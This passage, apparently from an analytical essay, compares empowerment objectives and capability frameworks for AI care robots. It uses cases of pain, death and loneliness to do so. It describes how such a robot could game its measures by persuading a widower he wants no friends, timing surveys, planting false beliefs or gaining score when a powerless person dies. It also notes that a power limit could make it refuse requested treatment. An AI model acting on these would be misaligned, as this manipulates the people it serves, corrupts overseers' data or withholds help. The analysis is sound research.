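Limiting how much power counts each year would not reverse the robot's choice between the treatments, whatever the limit. With a limit of 2 bits, the painful years score 12 and the comfortable years 6. With a limit of 1 bit, they score 6 and 3. The painful years always score at least twice as much because there are twice as many of them.

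Limiting how many years of life count could change the result. The health economist Alan Williams suggested that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of health, and that people who have had theirs should receive less. Meili and colleagues cite this idea as an inspiration for CALY-SWE. If the woman were 85, a robot that followed Williams's idea strictly might count none of her extra years. It would then choose the right treatment for the wrong reason, because it would be ignoring her remaining life rather than responding to her pain.

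### A deduction for pain

The most direct remedy is to subtract d bits for each year of pain. The painful years then score

6 × (3 − d),

which is less than 6 when d is greater than 2. If d is greater than 3, each painful year scores below 0 and therefore counts as worse than being dead.

| Objective | Six painful years | Three comfortable years |
|---|---|---|
| Bits × years | 18 | 6 |
| Same, but nothing above 2 bits counts | 12 | 6 |
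| ICECAP-A score × years | 4.90 | 2.55 |
| Bits × years, deducting 1 bit for pain | 12 | 6 |
| Deducting 2 bits | 6 | 6 |
| Deducting 2.5 bits | 3 | 6 |
| Deducting 4 bits | −6 | 6 |

Unlike the list and the limit, a deduction makes pain count even when a person can still do everything she could do before. It would also give the robot a reason to provide a permanent cure. Under Heitzig and Potham's neutral count, such a cure has no value if being in pain and being free of it are both possible goals.

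The difficulty is choosing d. Researchers could use a time trade-off survey to ask how many painless years with the same options would be as good as six painful ones. If the answer is four, the painful years are worth 4 × 3 = 12, so d is 1. If the answer is one, d is 2.5. But if the survey allowed no answer below zero, d could never come out above 3, much as CALY-SWE's one-year minimum left respondents no way to say that a life was worse than death.

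A fixed deduction is also harsh on people with few options. If d is 1.5, a woman with 3 bits still scores 1.5 in pain, but a prisoner with 1 bit scores −0.5. The same pain would make his life count as worse than death, but not hers. A robot acting on this score alone could raise it by letting him die.

Multiplying by a pain factor, as the QALY multiplies time by a health value, would avoid this. With a factor of 0.5, she would score 1.5 and he would score 0.5. But a man with advanced dementia and 0 bits would score 0 with or without pain, so the robot would gain nothing by relieving the pain. The designer therefore has to choose between a rule that can give a higher score when powerless people die and one that can give no credit for relieving their suffering.

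The choice of scale also affects how much suffering counts. In the fixed-horizon version of Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, a year at 3 bits with a deduction of d would score 1 − 2^(d−3). The ranking of the treatments reverses when d is about 2.3 instead of 2. Above 3, the score is negative and falls quickly. A deduction of 4 bits gives the year a score of −1, and a deduction of 6 bits gives it −7, enough to cancel eight painless years at 3 bits. A designer who wanted to give severe suffering special weight might welcome such a steep penalty, but Heitzig and Potham chose the formula to protect people from losing power.

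### A separate value for death

ICECAP scores give death the same value as having none of the listed capabilities, and individual power can likewise be equal for a dead person and a coma patient. A designer could distinguish death from powerlessness by valuing death at −b bits a year instead of 0. Keeping a powerless person alive would then be worth b bits a year.

In the illustrative case, the woman who chooses three comfortable years is dead for the other three, so her total becomes 6 − 3b. The comfortable years score higher only if d exceeds 2 + b/2, and a painful year counts as worse than death only if d exceeds 3 + b. If b is 1, the thresholds are 2.5 and 4 bits.

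Surveys have not found a reliable value for b, or even shown whether it should be positive. In the study of the ICECAP-O, the lowest state ranked above or below death depending on how many respondents were willing to place any life below death. Meili and colleagues restricted CALY-SWE weights to between 0 and 1 only for "this phase of development", so a later version could allow negative values. Setting those values would still mean dealing with the same disagreement among respondents.

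An average would fit few people well, since some respondents think life is always worth living and others don't. The robot could let each person set her own value of b in advance, as some people leave instructions about resuscitation. That would respect more views, but people change their minds. A high b would make the robot more reluctant to accept a later decision to stop treatment.

### Asking people how they are

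Asking people checks whether the robot's model of a life is correct, while the other four features change how the robot scores that life. The designer would keep the empowerment objective but regularly compare the model's estimates with people's answers. If the model estimates a woman's empowerment at 5 bits but she reports that she can be independent in only a few things, the model may have left out a broken lift or a controlling husband.

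Questions about specific results would help more than general ones. In the model of menus, a robot that assumes β = 3 offers 19 options and expects people to get the one they want 53% of the time. If people report getting it only 30% of the time, then β is about 2 and the best menu has seven options. The robot would learn that it was overwhelming people with options, without learning what any of them wanted.

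Some mismatches between the model's assumptions and survey results would be deliberate. In their 2025 model, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed itself to something better. They admit that this is unrealistic, but include it to give the robot a reason to make commitments. A survey finding that people trusted the robot would contradict this assumption without revealing a fault. The survey should measure whether people reached their goals, which the model estimates separately.

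People can also misreport their lives because they have adapted to having little or are depressed, and some cannot answer at all. For people who cannot make their own decisions, London and Heidari support the legal standard of "substituted judgement", under which someone else tries to make the decision the person would have made, given her values. They acknowledge the objection that it can be hard to know what she would have wanted.

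### When a questionnaire becomes a target

Health economists built these questionnaires to compare programmes such as befriending schemes, which have little power to change how their clients interpret the questions. An AI system that talks to someone every day has much more of that power, so rewarding it for raising people's answers could lead it to change how they interpret them instead of improving their capabilities.

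The ICECAP-O asks whether people can have the love and friendship they want, so a robot could raise a lonely widower's score by helping him make friends or by persuading him that he doesn't want any. Either way, his score could rise by as much as 0.267, slightly more than if he went from no independence to complete independence. Persuading him might be easier. The robot could also try to raise his score, again without directly altering his answers, by asking the questions when he was in a good mood or by not mentioning people with fuller lives.

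The wording of the ICECAP-A gives the robot less scope for this, but the robot could still lower his idea of what counts as "a lot" of love, friendship and support.

A robot can also exploit an empowerment score. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate list of goals or model of the world, leading to "wishful thinking". They also expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped people reach their goals.

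Using the answers only as a check reduces the danger, as long as people, not the robot, choose whom to ask and when. It doesn't remove the danger, because a company that keeps adjusting its system until the survey results look good is again optimizing for those results, though more slowly.

### Rules instead of a score

London and Heidari use capabilities without adding them up. They start from the set of lives a person could choose, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in, and pick out two groups within it. The first contains the lives in which she has at least a minimum of every fundamental capability. For these capabilities, they refer to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes life, bodily health, affiliation and play. The second contains the lives that are best by her own considered values, meaning that no other life in the set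 is at least as good for all of her goals and better for at least one.

They then set two conditions that any interaction with an AI system must meet to be morally permissible:

1. If she could live above every minimum before, she must still be able to.
2. For each of her best available lives, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values.

The first condition would stop a robot from exchanging one of a patient's fundamental capabilities for another if the exchange pushed her below a minimum. The second would stop it from replacing her option of going home with a choice of three care homes, if going home was one of the best lives available to her and no care home was as good by her values.

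London and Heidari also distinguish meaningful benefits from weak ones. A meaningful benefit improves a person's fundamental capabilities or her ability to pursue the life she values. A smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up her phone gives her a new option, but the benefit is weak because, for most people, that option advances none of the plans that matter to them. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the speaker could add as much power as a wheelchair if each let her achieve the same number of new goals with equal reliability.

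For the woman choosing between treatments, neither life has to be better than the other. The six-year life might let her see a grandchild start school, while the three-year life would spare her the pain. If she cares about both, each life is among the best available to her, and the robot must not remove either option. This is better than any of the scores in the table because it leaves the decision to her.

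The framework's two conditions don't rank the treatments if she cannot decide between them. They also don't settle which of two patients should get the only hospital bed when each will lose a life she values without it. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an answer in both cases, though not necessarily a good one. London and Heidari limit their model to competent adults at the time of the interaction and leave out how abilities and choices develop over a whole life, so applying it to length of life goes beyond its stated scope. They also treat a person's values as fixed, but a robot that persuaded the widower to want no friends would have changed the standard that the second condition relies on.

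The framework allows some interference with a person's choices. In London and Heidari's example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and a friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man has not noticed his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off harms him less than the journey would. All four conditions must hold, so the framework would not justify overruling a well-informed person who has decided, after long thought, to give up options or years of life.

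### Whether an AI system can avoid a list

Heitzig and Potham name this framework when they object to lists of fundamental capabilities. Their objection is serious for a machine that has to apply such a list itself, because it would need a definition of affiliation, a threshold for how much is enough, and a way to determine which lives a particular person would consider worth choosing.

London and Heidari want to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary for judging a system, starting before anyone builds it. They do not currently intend anyone to automate their conditions, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tried.

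Ratti and Graves likewise use capabilities to guide people who design and audit AI tools, especially in medicine. They draw on Nussbaum's list, although they note that it is unclear where her threshold lies. An auditor would identify which central capabilities a tool affects and then examine the conversion factors that determine whether people can benefit from it. A bicycle greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may add little in a desert. Similarly, a diagnostic tool might do little for the health of patients who live too far from a hospital to get treatment. An empowerment objective could also account for this distance if the robot's model included it.

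Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) draws a distinction that explains part of the disagreement. "Ethics and AI" compares a system's tasks and goals with moral commitments that people already hold, while "ethics in AI" tries to build such commitments into the system's data, training and model. Ratti argues that the capability approach can serve either purpose, but that each requires different skills. An auditor can notice when a list of capabilities doesn't fit a case, so a list that is good enough for an auditor may be too crude for a machine to maximize.

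Heitzig and Potham are right to be wary of putting a list of capabilities into the objective, but they still have to choose a set of possible goals, and that choice can distort their score. A list kept outside the objective would help auditors notice when a robot was increasing people's power while leaving them lonely or in pain.

### Weighting goals by what people probably want

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the robot multiplies each term in the sum by its current estimate of the probability that the person has the corresponding goal. If the robot learns quickly and forgets slowly, it comes to behave like an ordinary assistant that pursues its best guess of the person's goal. If it forgets quickly, it stays close to pure empowerment.

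This would bring suffering into the score without a separate deduction. In the earlier example, the woman can go to any of eight places, and each goal specifies both the place and whether she is in pain. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to her wanting to be free of pain. If she is always in pain, the weighted sum is 0.01 and her power is log₂ 0.01 = −6.64 bits. If she is never in pain, the sum is 0.99 and her power is −0.01 bits. A cure would therefore gain about 6.6 bits, whereas it would gain nothing under the neutral count. Death is scored in the same way, so if the robot assigns a 0.1% probability to her wanting to be dead, death scores about −10 bits.

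However, the probability that someone wants a thing is different from how much she wants it. Nearly everyone would rather not have an itch, so the robot might be 99% sure about that too, and curing the itch would then gain as much as ending agony. Small differences between probabilities close to 100% also change the score a lot. If the robot's confidence that she wants to be free of pain rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gain from a cure rises from 6.6 bits to 10. A survey that asked people to trade years of life against pain would measure more directly how much they want to avoid it.

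### Power as a limit on another objective

A robot could also pursue some other aim, such as doing what its user asks, as long as it did not reduce people's power too much. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term power must never fall, though they warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. They also give a version that permits an action only if

expected future penalty ≤ present penalty / (1 − γᵣ).

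The right-hand side is the total penalty if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever. Within this limit, the robot could learn what its user wants and help her get it. It could treat her pain because she wants relief, even if the measure of power has no term for pain.

Unfortunately, the limit inherits the formula's trouble with death. Suppose one person has 3 bits, γᵣ is 0.9, and the other parameters are 1. The present penalty is 0.125, so the limit is 0.125/0.1 = 1.25. If the model ends when she dies, an action that killed her at once would bring a single penalty of 1, and the rule would permit it. If the model instead counts her as dead at every later step, the penalty for killing her is 10, and the rule forbids it. But everyone dies eventually. Even if she kept her 3 bits for another 50 steps, the total would be about 1.30, slightly over the limit. Unless the robot could increase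 her power, the rule would forbid everything it could do, including nothing at all. (Heitzig and Potham do not discuss these cases, which follow from their formula.)

A limit could also make the robot refuse treatment that a person asks for, such as a painkiller that makes her drowsy.

An AI objective could compare people's power with a baseline rather than require that it never decline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how much less empowerment a bystander has with an assistant that has learned to help its user than with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. A loss that would have happened anyway therefore does not count against the assistant. In the simulations, bystanders lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, which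 suggests that a better objective could prevent much of the harm. But the study uses the comparison only to measure harm, not to limit what the assistant does.

### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested any of the five features in an empowerment objective. The pain deduction and the separate value for death rest on arithmetic for invented cases, which can reveal a contradiction but not how a trained system would behave. Heitzig and Potham present goal weighting and the limit on lost power but leave empirical work to a later paper, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. London and Heidari support their framework with definitions, arguments and examples.

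Researchers have tested simpler empowerment objectives, mostly with simulated people but also with real people in two small experiments. The Lunar Lander experiment by Du and colleagues comes closest to using people's answers as a check, because players' comments suggested a loss of control that the landing rate alone would not have shown.

The questionnaires have a much longer record in surveys and clinical trials. But no AI system in those settings stood to gain from better answers, so the record cannot show how well the questionnaires would measure capability if one did.
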